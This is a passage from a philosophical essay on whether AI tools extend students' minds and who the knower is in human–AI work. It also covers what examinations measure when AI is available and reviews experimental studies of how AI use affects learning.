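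Palermos starts from the view that a belief is knowledge only if a reliable and responsible process produced it. The process is responsible if the believer would notice part of it going wrong, which is similar to what Pritchard requires of someone who relies on a device. Close collaborators notice such problems for each other, as when a mathematician sees weak peaks in an experiment's data and alerts the physicist. Palermos concludes that the reliability and responsibility belong to the group, so the group is the knower. A person asking for directions and the stranger who gives them do not form such a group, because she has little influence on what he tells her.

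By this standard, the copying student and her tool are not a group either. The student who works back and forth with the tool has a better case, since she notices that it has entered a patient twice, and it may point out that she has misread her plot. But the argument is about where the *support* for a belief comes from, and Palermos deliberately leaves open who holds the belief. The group's belief might be just the belief of a single representative, who in this pair would most obviously be the student. "The pair knows" would then mean little more than that the student believes something she and the tool have checked together.

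The case for a joint knower looks stronger for know-how. Palermos and Tollefsen argue in *Group Know-How* (2016) that what a group knows how to do, such as improvise jazz, does not always reduce to what its members know how to do. In *Collective Practical Knowledge Is a Fragmented Interrogative Capacity*, Habgood-Coote describes a NASA team building a space shuttle. One specialist designs the software, another makes the fuel and another builds the fuselage, and none knows anything about the others' tasks. In a 2014 survey about a very similar case, 116 people rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. Their average agreement was 6.48 that the group knew how to do the job and 3.10 that any member did.

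People might say the same about a student who frames the question and interprets the result while her tool writes and runs the code. But the people who make the shuttle's fuel know how to make fuel, and Habgood-Coote builds the group's know-how out of its members' partial knowledge. If the tool knows nothing, the pair has only the student's share of the knowledge, even though the tool does the rest of the work.

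Palermos and Tollefsen, in Habgood-Coote's summary, ask whether a group's members interact so closely that the group as a whole can hold itself to the standards of the activity. A student and a tool that correct each other might manage this. Jonathan Birch's conditions for two people are harder to meet. Each person has to act in ways that help the other coordinate, as when a pianist in a duet raises her head at the start of a phrase, and has to know how to adjust when the other slips. A tool does something like this if it prompts the student with "Are these the same patients both times?" before choosing a test, but not if it guesses and carries on.

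### Notebook or colleague?

Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, doubts that collaboration usually creates a group that knows. Suppose a scientist believes a colleague's report of a calibration reading. She knows the colleague's record and would notice an obvious error, so her own abilities contribute significantly to her success. Pritchard calls this *socially facilitated* knowledge. If the two work together for years, with constant feedback, the colleague's thinking may become part of her own cognitive process. Her knowledge is then *socially extended*, but it is still hers. *Distributed* knowledge belongs to the group and not to its members, so it requires a group agent with beliefs. Pritchard thinks anyone who claims that a team has distributed knowledge must show why the two more modest descriptions aren't enough.

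He describes technology in a similar way. An astronomer first uses the Hubble telescope as an instrument, but with enough practice she may talk of "seeing" the cosmos through it, and the telescope may then be part of her cognitive process. Likewise, the AI tool facilitates the student's knowledge when she copies from it, and might extend that knowledge when she works with it closely. Neither case requires a further knower.

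An AI tool is more like a colleague than a telescope is. It composes new answers, takes follow-up questions and can object to what the student says. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, denies that it is really telling her anything. He argues that making an assertion requires understanding other minds, which requires understanding causes, and that language models cannot learn causal relations. The last premise is hard to accept for a tool that can change a line of code, run it and work out from the result what went wrong.

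Responsibility is a better reason to group the tool with notebooks. K. Brad Wray, in *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* (2018), argues that Pritchard's theory has difficulty when another knower, rather than an artefact, extends someone's thinking. Pritchard requires a knower to take responsibility for her beliefs, but scientists are unwilling to take responsibility for what their collaborators do. When someone on a team falsifies evidence, the others insist that only that person is to blame. Pritchard answers that socially extended knowledge was always individual knowledge, and that the team has only discovered that one member was not contributing to its successes.

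Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, finds Pritchard's view unconvincing. Suppose the head of a laboratory has relied on a research assistant for so long that the assistant's work is part of the head's thinking. The assistant then grows disillusioned and starts falsifying data. If Pritchard is right, the head's own cognitive process has gone wrong and the head should be blamed, but in practice people blame the assistant.

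Nothing like this happens with an AI tool. If the tool invents a reading for one of the 20 patients, the student may complain to the company, but the instructor will hold her responsible for handing it in. So the tool can extend her thinking, as a telescope might, while the credit and blame remain hers. This also weakens the case for the pair as the knower, because only she can answer for the belief.

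Palermos's own *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’* gives a practical reason to hold groups responsible as well as individuals. A team that only looks for individuals to blame could replace every member and still keep the poor communication that let their mistakes through. Poor communication can also let a mistake through here, if the student forgets to mention that the patients are the same and the tool doesn't prompt her to. It is worth looking for faults in the exchange as well as in her, but this doesn't require a joint knower, just as engineers can look for faults in how the parts of a bridge fit together without holding the bridge responsible.

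### Joint units of human and AI

Several recent authors think that the existing categories do not fit generative AI at all. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with a speaker who, partway through a sentence about Gilles Deleuze's writing, can't find the right word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The paper develops the idea of "midtention", which Barandiaran and Almendros introduced in 2024. It covers cases in which a system's contributions become part of a person's intentional creation of something, while the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it.

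Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also consider how finely the two contributions mix. They count exchanging whole paragraphs, images or answers only as conversation, and they put much of today's use of ChatGPT in that category. Midtention happens at a smaller scale, for example when a tool completes a line of code as the student types it. But the human being is still the author, so this is no argument for a joint knower. A sense of authorship is also weak evidence of knowledge. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo allow that someone may adopt a suggestion out of trust or laziness, and Calvisius Sabinus sincerely felt that he knew the poems his slaves had memorized.

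Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models are "extension relations", which help make up human action and change the purposes and norms that guide it, rather than mere tools or quasi-subjects. The point about purposes is useful here because a tool that filters and ranks information can steer its user, and Noller discusses the worry that digital systems often serve a company's interests instead of the user's. If a tool encouraged the student to finish quickly because quick answers kept customers happy, she might be acting partly on someone else's ends. That would complicate her claim to act on the belief for her own ends, but it wouldn't add another believer, and Noller doesn't think AI systems are autonomous moral subjects.

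Levin's is the only one of these proposals that introduces a new subject. In *Vibe-Creation*, Levin (2026) holds that a person and a generative AI together produce a "Third Entity", an "emergent epistemic agent" distinct from both. The person's intentions, and therefore her next questions, change as the answers come in, so the result isn't simply the sum of two contributions. Levin adds that only the human has a stake in the outcome and remains accountable for it.

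Intentions do change in this way, but they also change when someone argues with a friend or drafts an essay, and Levin offers no test for when a new agent has appeared. Another problem is that the Third Entity exists only during the act of creation, while knowledge usually lasts longer. When the instructor questions the student on Thursday about work she did on Monday, the Third Entity no longer exists, and if anyone still knows why the paired test was right, it is the student.

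### Does the tool believe anything?

The tool could be a knower on its own. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the title question into whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they are disposed to act in the organised way that beliefs and desires would explain.

They answer yes to the first part. Their main example is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a second program, a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The researchers had also left a quarter of the possible games out of the model's training, and it played just as well in those, so it had not merely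 memorised games.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second part open. Coding agents plan, test and revise their own work, and it is natural to explain this by what they believe and want. But a user sets their goals, and many of them start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Small changes in wording can also greatly change a model's behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs. One possible reply is that each session produces a separate agent. Another is that a single stable agent wants to please its users and doesn't always say what it believes.

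If each session is a separate agent, Monday's may believe that the student's data call for a paired test, while Tuesday's has no information about her patients. The general rule about when to use a paired test could persist between sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, could hold something like stored beliefs, while active beliefs would exist only while the model processes a prompt. But the weights may not hold genuine beliefs, because they do not change in response to evidence during use.

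Other philosophers are more confident. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, starting from the observation that it answers questions and makes suggestions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that agents built on language models have beliefs and desires according to several leading theories, but allows that a theory which ties belief to the inner workings of human minds may exclude them. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, suggest that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, without reasoning.

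The tool therefore may or may not hold the belief about the paired test. In a sense it acts on that belief when it runs the analysis, though for a goal the student set. It often gives better reasons than the copying student could, but it can't take responsibility for them. Even if the tool does know which test is right, she doesn't know any less. After an instructor tells a student which test is right, both can know it, and a tool that knew things would be more like the instructor.

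### One tool, many users

Shared resources make it harder to say whose mind has been extended. Suppose four students share a folder of notes, which the tool searches whenever one of them asks about statistics. One student wrote the entry on paired tests, and all four rely on it. If that entry can be part of a belief at all, it might be part of four separate beliefs, one for each student, just as a shared wall is part of two separate houses.

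If the shared folder counts as part of each student's beliefs, one student could change what the other three believe by replacing "paired" with "two-sample" overnight, though nothing had happened to those three. Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, that the person consciously accepted the information in the past, would limit this problem, because the other three haven't accepted the new version. It would also exclude the original entry from the beliefs of any student who hadn't read and accepted it.

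Harris would say that the folder belongs to a larger system, not to any student's mind. Nobody thinks a sailor on Hutchins's ship grows to include the whole navigation team, and a person with a notebook may be the smallest case of the same arrangement. Harris also suggests that someone with two phones need not belong to two hybrid agents, since a single hybrid could include her and both phones. This doesn't settle whether four people who share a tool form four hybrids that overlap in the folder or one hybrid that includes all four people.

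A study group that checks its notes together might qualify as one agent, but the millions of people who use the same language model don't. LSE's *Who Knows?* contrasts a sports team, which can have a mind of its own, with the inhabitants of Edinburgh, who are not a single agent even if they all know the same thing.

### When no one knows

The remaining possibility is that there is knowledge but no knower. In the 1960s, Karl Popper argued that books of logarithms printed by a computer contain knowledge even if nobody uses them for years. Ronald Giere later applied the idea to large experiments. He thought that thinking can be distributed over a research team and its instruments, but that we should say only that a result "has been scientifically established", not that the team knows it. Palermos objects that epistemologists have always assumed that knowledge belongs to somebody.

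The disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge", because both sides can accept that a page may contain a truth nobody believes. A student can now easily produce such a page. She pastes in an assignment about a drug trial, an agent correctly analyses the data with a paired test, and she submits the file without opening it. She has no belief about which test is right. If the tool has none either, nobody yet knows the answer, and the instructor might be the first to know it when he marks her work.

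## The objection that nothing individual would be left to assess

The instructor who learns the answer before his student does still has to give her a mark, and it is hard to see how he could if her AI tool is part of her mind. The tool's work would be her work, and every other student with the same tool would deserve much the same mark.

### The argument and its two uses

In steps, the objection is this:

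1. An examination should establish what a student knows and can do.
2. If her tool is part of her cognition, what she knows and can do includes what the tool contributes.
3. So the mark she gets with the tool is her true mark, and an examiner who bans the tool removes part of her mind.
4. Students with the same tool perform much alike.

Therefore marks stop distinguishing students, and copying from the tool stops being cheating, because nobody cheats by consulting her own mind.

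Some philosophers find this conclusion absurd and use it against extended cognition. Aizawa does this with his story of Otis, a student with smuggled cards. NDPR's *Extended Epistemology* (2018), a review of the book that contains the story, describes a second student, Opie, who goes to class, does the homework and studies hard. Both score 92. Otis compares his cards to the calculators that everyone could use, but the professor fails him. Aizawa thinks the case supports his requirement of underived content.

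Others accept at least part of the conclusion. The head of the English exam board OCR once suggested letting pupils use Google in their main school examinations, and a campaigner replied that exams have to test what children carry in their heads. Pritchard and Palermos side cautiously with the exam board in *Should Students Use the Web During Exams?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. They require the search engine to be reliable, and the student to notice when it goes wrong and understand what it gives her. They admit they don't understand the claim that there are seven dimensions besides space-time, so they wouldn't know it whether they remembered it or looked it up. These requirements leave an examiner something to test, since two students with the same search engine can differ in what they notice and understand.

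### Wheeler's examination hall

Wheeler (2011), in *Thinking Beyond the Brain*, makes a longer case for technology in examinations. He lists aids that a student might use, from pen and paper, slide rules and basic calculators, through the internet and her own smartphone, to a search engine wired into her brain. Examiners already allow the first few, so anyone who wants to draw the line at a later one needs a reason for drawing it there.

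One possible reason to assess students without AI tools is that education is about unaided performance. Swimming's governing body similarly declared that its sport is essentially about the athlete's physical performance, and it later banned full-length suits after the 2009 World Championships. But an examiner who applied this principle strictly would also have to ban pen and paper.

Another objection is that technology is artificial. Wheeler suspects that many people would forbid a synthetic pill that boosted a student's thinking just before an exam, but allow a natural supplement that had the same effect over several months. He answers that human beings have always thought with tools, so using them is as natural as digestion. That may be true, but it doesn't show that tools should be allowed in exams, since talking to other people is also natural and examiners forbid it.

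A third is that everyone can have the same search engine, whereas a smartphone full of a student's own notes is personal to her. According to extended cognition, though, the more closely a device fits its owner's habits and interests, the stronger the case that it is part of her mind, and "surely we want to allow that into the examination hall". So, contrary to the usual judgment, there is a better case for admitting her own phone than for admitting a shared computer.

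Wheeler then considers the reply that examiners choose what to test, which is why using a calculator may be cheating in one mathematics paper and acceptable in another. At first he thinks extended cognition overrides such choices, because the examiner is testing the student's mind. But he then concedes that a mind that sometimes extends beyond the head may at other times work entirely inside it, and that an examiner who wants to test it in that condition can ban the technology.

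This concession gives up step 3 and leaves only Wheeler's view that finding the right information quickly now arguably matters more than remembering it, so schools should perhaps concentrate on educating people together with their tools. That is a view about what education is for. Someone who thinks all cognition takes place inside the body could agree with it, and someone who believes in extended minds could still want every doctor to know common drug doses by heart.

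### Lodge's crisis of inference

Jason Lodge took up the same problem for generative AI in May 2026. According to CRADLE's *Entangled intelligence* (2026), which announced his seminar at Deakin University, universities have settled on two "lanes", either securing an assessment by removing the tool or permitting the tool within their existing rules. Lodge argued that both often rely on an outdated "internalist" picture of thinking as something one mind does alone. He holds that a tool becomes part of the thinking system once it is genuinely integrated. If teachers are assessing a hybrid of human and machine, the evidence they used to trust may no longer measure what they think it does.

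In Kusumastuti's report of the seminar, Lodge distinguished the acute problem of pressure to do something about cheating now from the chronic problem of what to teach and assess. Supervised examinations may relieve the pressure for a while, but they don't solve the chronic problem.

Lodge is right that an aided essay is poor evidence of what one student can do alone, but that doesn't mean the hybrid is the only thing left to assess. A navy can treat navigation as the work of a whole crew, as Hutchins did, and still test whether one sailor can take a bearing. Lodge seems to want something similar. *Entangled evidence* (2026), AERC's announcement of his Melbourne talk, gives the aim as finding valid ways to map "the cognitive agency that remains", which would be pointless if nothing individual remained.

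### Is the tool part of the student?

The condition in step 2 is probably false for most students. A student who opened an account last week and pastes in her assignment fails nearly every test for extension. Even a student who has relied on her tool for years can claim at most the notes she put there, because she had no belief about this morning's data before she asked the tool.

People also tend to check tools when mistakes matter, as in an examination. Isaac Record and Boaz Miller studied drivers who navigate by phone and, NDPR reports, concluded that the phone fails Clark and Chalmers's requirement of automatic trust. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* proposes reserving the term "constitutive extension" for things like Otto's notebook and using "adaptive extension" for AI tools, whose users have to adjust their trust to the task.

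*Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, a conference talk from April 2026, predicts that AI will become a seamless part of students' thinking, so that using it feels as natural as remembering. If it does, step 2 will apply to many more students, though the objection would still need its other steps. The talk also holds that nobody can offload the character traits that make a good thinker.

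### What an examination samples

Step 1 is true only if it means that an examination should establish *some* of what a student knows and can do. A statistics exam does not test her French or her swimming, although both abilities are entirely her own.

An examiner may even exclude something in the student's own head that would help her answer the question. In calculus, a student may have to find the slope of a curve "from first principles", working it out from the definition. Most students who can do this also remember a rule that gives the answer in one line, but they get no marks for using it. So a student isn't entitled to use something in an examination just because it is part of her mind. This also answers Aizawa, because the professor can fail Otis without deciding whether his cards are part of his memory.

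Which tools a student may use depends on the construct being assessed. Yao (2026), in *What Does the Credential Still Certify?*, argues that an institution can't certify that people have an ability while letting them delegate that same ability without limit. Translation software may help a foreign student show what she knows about t-tests, but in a language examination it does the task she is being tested on. Yao adds that the limit on delegation should not rest on the faults of current AI systems and would apply equally to a tool that was never wrong.

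Step 3 assumes that a student has only one true mark. In test theory, a person's true score is the average she would get if she took the same test many times under the same conditions, without learning from it or getting tired. Different conditions give different true scores. Someone may read the bottom line of an optician's chart with her glasses on and only the top line with them off, and both results are accurate. A driving test uses the first result because she will wear her glasses on the road.

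Taking away an integrated tool may still change what an examiner measures. Heersmink and Knight (2018), in *Distributed learning*, distinguish removing a crutch, which a learner was going to discard anyway, from knocking down a bridge to see how people get across without it. A student who has organised all her work around a tool may do worse without it than she would after a month's practice, and an examiner should not mistake her first attempt for the best she could do alone. (Aids that a disabled student needs in order to take the examination at all are a separate matter.)

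### How alike are students with the same tool?

Some evidence supports step 4. Inoshita and colleagues had a language model improve student essays and divided the originals into three groups by paragraph coherence. The groups' average scores on a five-point scale rose from 2.09, 2.92 and 3.49 to 4.07, 4.09 and 4.12, so the gap between the lowest and highest groups shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05.

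The effect depended on what Inoshita and colleagues measured and what they asked for. The essays became more varied in how many points of view they considered. A request just to improve the essay made them more alike in the depth of their arguments, but a request to strengthen the argument and answer objections made them less alike. Every essay in a group was also given the same instruction, whereas students write their own, and some ask much better questions than others.

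Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. On their own, people got 55.5 per cent right, and the stronger model, GPT-4o, got 71 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by an estimated 24 percentage points on average. The weakest performers gained most, and the gap between strong and weak performers shrank by about 59 per cent.

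The gap did not disappear, and people's ranking changed. Riedl and Weidmann used each person's answers to estimate one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. The correlation between the two was at most about 0.64, where 1 would mean that each perfectly predicted the other. People who were better at working out what the AI knew did better with it, but no better alone. Both AI models are now old, and a tool that answered every question correctly would leave much less room for such differences. But step 4 is false for the tools Riedl and Weidmann studied.

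Being able to converse with the AI also seems to matter. In a second data set, 1,621 people did reading and reasoning tasks, and those with AI help saw a finished recommendation that they could not question. On every item the AI got wrong, those with AI help did worse than people working alone. They also differed greatly in how readily they deferred to the AI. Someone's mark in such a test depends partly on how often the AI is right.

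Steps 2 and 4 are also in tension. If a tool counts as part of a student's thinking only when she monitors and corrects it, as Andrada's test for know-how suggests, then she contributes something an examiner can assess. If automatic trust is enough, many students could pass on the same answers unchanged, but it is then much less plausible that the answers express what each student knows.

### Two students and five marks

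Suppose Nadia and Tom take two equally hard versions of a statistics paper, each with 100 short questions worth one mark apiece. They use the same AI tool on the first version and work without it on the second. The instructor also gives the first version to the tool alone, and it scores 85.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain from the tool | Margin over the tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
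| Nadia | 75 | 88 | 13 | 3 |
| Tom | 35 | 87 | 52 | 2 |

The instructor can see from the 85 what a student can score by copying everything. He can also see that the aided paper measures differences between students only coarsely, because a student can improve on the tool by 15 marks at most.

He can infer from the marks of 88 and 87 that both students can produce good answers to questions like these with this tool. A difference of one mark is too small to rank them, because if the questions are independent, chance alone will typically move a mark in this range by about three. He also cannot infer that Tom knows much statistics, since someone who knew none could have scored 85.

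Nadia's margin of three over the tool is no easier to interpret, because she may have corrected three of its mistakes and changed nothing else, or corrected nine and spoiled six correct answers. To find out which, the instructor has to compare her answers with the tool's question by question, much as the paired t-test compares each patient with himself.

The instructor can use the marks of 75 and 35 to judge what each student can do alone, at least on questions of this kind. A difference of 40 marks is far too large to put down to chance. But the instructor can't tell from the 35 why Tom did badly. Relying on the tool may have kept him from learning, or he may have been struggling before he used it. Separating these explanations requires an experiment comparing students who had the tool with students who didn't.

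The gain from the tool does not reliably measure how well someone works with it. Tom gained 52 marks, four times Nadia's 13, mainly because he started lower. Copying alone would have given him 50 of those marks and her 10 of hers.

Nadia's knowledge could have helped her more than it did. If she could tell which 15 questions the tool got wrong, and could answer three quarters of them correctly, she would score about 96. On the same assumption, Tom would answer 35 per cent of them correctly and score about 90. Both scores are probably too high, because the questions the tool gets wrong are probably harder than average. Even on these figures, the gap between the two students would shrink from 40 marks to about six. With a tool this good, students who know very different amounts may get similar marks.

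None of these inferences depends on where Tom's mind ends. If the tool is part of his mind, the 87 is evidence of what he can do with his whole mind, and the 35 is evidence of what he can do without that part. If the tool is only an aid, they show what he can do with and without help. Either way, the instructor still needs to decide which of these abilities the course is about.

### Is it still cheating?

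Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) write in *Validity matters more than cheating* that in everyday use, cheating in education means deceiving someone to get an unfair advantage. Other definitions mention breaking the rules or list forbidden acts, and some lists are so long that more than 90 per cent of students count as cheats. By most of these definitions, Otis cheated, because he hid his cards from the professor. Using them would still be cheating if they were part of his memory, just as taking steroids is cheating even though the muscle they build is part of the swimmer's body.

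The rule needs a justification too. One justification is that cheats gain an unfair advantage. Bouville objects that this treats education as a race, and one student's undeserved grade should not lower anyone else's where examiners mark against a fixed standard. Dawson and colleagues reply that graduates who lack the abilities they are supposed to have make everyone's degree worth less. Another justification is that cheats learn less, but so may students who take a part-time job, and universities don't punish them for it.

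Dawson and colleagues think cheating is a problem mainly because it makes marks misleading, and that several other things do the same. On this view, Tom's 87 can be a problem even if the instructor allowed the tool and Tom deceived no one, because anyone who reads it as evidence that he can analyse data alone will be badly wrong. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) likewise argues that once everyone has a tool that can produce the work, a mark no longer certifies that the student did the thinking. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) therefore advises institutions to ask what ability an assignment is meant to reveal before they write rules about cheating.

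Many university policies seem to do this poorly. Yao had four language models score the public guidance of 30 universities against written criteria. The policies scored higher on stating how students may use AI than on explaining what evidence of their ability would remain. Yao treats the exact scores as exploratory because no human scorers checked them.

### Unequal tools

Copying aside, the objection has an awkward consequence for fairness. Suppose a third student, Lena, knows exactly as much as Tom but can't afford his tool. Her tool scores 60 on its own, and she improves on it by the same two marks. She gets 62 and he gets 87, and the 25-mark difference comes entirely from what each could afford.

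If the tools are parts of their minds, step 3 implies that Tom is the more able student. Lena would then have no grounds for complaint, because examiners don't compensate people for having worse memories than their classmates. Most people would think she does have grounds, which suggests that they don't count a subscription as part of a student's ability.

An examiner can make the tools equal by giving every student the same one, but then usually can't admit each student's extended mind as it is. By Wheeler's own reasoning, the best candidates for being part of someone's mind are personal devices, full of their owner's notes and fitted to her habits. A standard tool that the university hands out on the day is not part of any student's mind.

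Students with equal tools would still get different results, and perhaps they should. Ben Kotzee, in the same book as Aizawa's story, argues that students deserve credit for learning to use a technology correctly, not because it has become part of them. In the Danish school examinations that Heersmink and Knight describe, pupils can use most of the internet but can't communicate with each other. They still have to know what to look for and judge what they find, and some do this better than others.

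### What an employer can rely on

People who never see the examination also use a degree to learn what a graduate can do. Yao distinguishes the validity of a single assessment from the validity of the credential, the institution's claim about a graduate based on all her assessments. An employer who reads "competent in data analysis" on a transcript will probably assume that the competence belongs to the graduate herself.

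Tom may not be able to use his AI tool at work. Suppose a hospital hires him and forbids him to put patients' records into an outside tool. The hospital can then learn a good deal about how he will do from his 35 without the tool, but very little from his 87 with it. Even where AI is allowed, the company behind his tool may change it, or his new employer may use a different one. Employers therefore have a reason to ask which abilities last without the tool, even if they expect their staff to use AI every day.

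An employer that does provide the tool can't rely only on the 35 and the 75, because Riedl and Weidmann found that people's ability when working alone only partly predicts their ability with AI. The 87 isn't much help either, because the employer could get 85 from the tool without hiring anyone. It needs to know what Tom would add, and on this paper he added two marks.

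## What students can do when the tool is taken away

Tom's 35 marks without his tool don't show whether relying on it kept him from learning statistics. To find out whether AI tools have this effect, researchers let some people work with a tool and others without one, then test everyone without it. If the researchers assign the tool at random, a large difference between the two groups' test scores is probably due to the tool.

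The final test is needed because people can do a task well without learning much from it. A student who crams the night before a test may pass it and soon forget the material. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) define performance as what people observably do during a task, often with support, and learning as a lasting change that lets them retain a skill and apply it elsewhere independently. They criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies for setting out to measure AI's effect on "student learning" but reporting a large gain in "academic performance". They think the gain probably reflects immediate success at the task.

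### What people remember

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave beginners in computer science 30 minutes to solve three small problems in the programming language C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT-4.5 and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the code and the Google group 69. Both groups then answered ten questions about the work without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent on these questions and the Google group 53. Two days later, on the same questions, the ChatGPT group scored 39 per cent and the Google group 52.

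The gap hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT group had probably learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Straight after the session, 85 per cent of the Google group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of the ChatGPT group. On average, the Google group considered 81 per cent of their code their own work, and the ChatGPT group 45 per cent.

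The questions covered some general programming but also details of the solutions, so they partly tested memory of one piece of work. Someone could forget every line and still be able to write the program again, but nobody asked these students to do that. The Google group also averaged about 24 minutes of work and the ChatGPT group 16, which may explain part of the difference. Bergh and Vassar chose not to correct for time because the tool had produced the time savings. That makes sense for measuring the tool's overall effect, but a student who spent the eight minutes she saved rereading her code might have remembered more of it.

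About half of the ChatGPT group pasted in the problems and accepted the solutions, while the rest wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check it. The group's averages combine both kinds of students. Bergh and Vassar also describe an earlier experiment in which AI help raised Python beginners' coding scores and made no significant difference to their retention, even a week later.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, while recording electrical activity at their scalps (EEG). The ChatGPT users were worst at quoting from their own essays, felt the least ownership of them and showed the weakest connectivity, meaning statistical links between signals from different parts of the scalp. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote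 without it and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT. Some of the effects remained after the switch, and Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

The study became well known, but its evidence is weak. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in a comment on the study that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also point out that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately after the switch. People who used the search engine quoted about as well as those with no tool, which doesn't fit the idea that delegating more always means remembering less. Someone can also understand her own argument without being able to quote a sentence of it.

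The EEG results are even harder to interpret. Stanković and colleagues note that weaker connectivity could reflect attention, strategy or motivation. An extended theorist would expect less brain activity if part of the thinking happened outside the brain. An embedded theorist would expect it too, because on that view the tool makes the task easier.

### What people can do

Skills need a different test, one that asks people to solve new problems. Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, compared unsupervised homework with supervised examinations at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Every class averaged between 91 and 100 on homework. On the final examination, two business calculus classes averaged 73 and 76, and two classes in Calculus III, a more advanced and spatial course, averaged 57 and 53. Linear algebra classes averaged between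 58 and 79 in spring 2025, when the final was mostly computational, and about 50 in the autumn, when it was more conceptual.

Wang and colleagues conclude that homework in the harder courses has come to measure the tool's ability more than the student's. Requiring handwritten homework made little difference, and they suggest that students can just copy out an AI's solution.

Their midterm results suggest another explanation for much of the gap. Students also took the midterms under supervision and without AI, yet one Calculus III class averaged 82 on the midterm and 57 on the final. In the autumn linear algebra classes, marks fell by 33 to 38 points from midterm to final. Taking away the tool can't explain these falls, because students had it for neither exam. The finals may just have been harder, although students may also have relied more on AI as the material became more difficult.

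Wang and colleagues also make too much of one linear algebra class in which students with higher homework marks tended to do slightly worse on the final (a correlation of –0.18). In a class of 25 to 30 students, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero more than a third of the time. They have no record of who used AI and no marks from before chatbots existed. Students could consult books and each other before chatbots too, so homework marks may already have been much higher than examination marks.

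*PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily solve, and this did lasting harm to their performance on later supervised questions that tested retention. This fits the simple explanation that students who let a tool solve problems for them get less practice.

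A trial in a school gives better evidence about cause. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an examination without any help. Every examination problem resembled one they had practised. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a tutoring version instructed to give hints and withhold answers.

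Pupils who had only their books averaged 28 per cent in practice and 32 per cent in the examination. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 percentage points but lowered examination scores by about five. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores, raising them by 36 points, but made no detectable difference to examination scores, so pupils who used it learned no more than they would have from their books.

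The tutoring version also had correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the trial can't show how much of its advantage over the plain chatbot came from giving hints. The plain chatbot was right only about half the time, but exam results were not much worse on topics where it made more mistakes. Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that pupils relied on it instead of working through the problems themselves.

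More accurate tools would not solve that problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments in which GPT-5 helped adults with short problems. In the two experiments on fractions, the researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solutions in advance. After about ten minutes, they removed the tool without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

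In the first experiment, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of the final problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weaker participants in the AI group could pass by asking the AI. The second experiment, with 585 people, avoided this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap was smaller, with AI users at 71 per cent and the others at 77. In the third, which tested reading comprehension in 168 people, AI users scored 76 per cent and the others 89.

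It's unlikely that ten minutes with a chatbot took away anyone's ability to do fractions. The people who worked alone had just practised on a dozen similar problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The chatbot users may also have tried less hard. In the first experiment they skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, against 11 per cent for those who had worked alone, and there was no penalty for skipping. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance. Nobody tested the participants again the next day, so the results show how people perform just after losing a tool, and may not show much about what they have learned.

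It isn't clear whether AI use affects memory for facts more than skill. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found slightly more favourable effects on problem-solving tasks than on tasks that involve acquiring knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How people used the tool

These averages combine people who asked for answers with people who asked for explanations. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent of those with GPT-5 said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had scored about the same on the initial test, but people chose how to use the tool, so they may have differed in other ways, such as how much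 they cared about the task.

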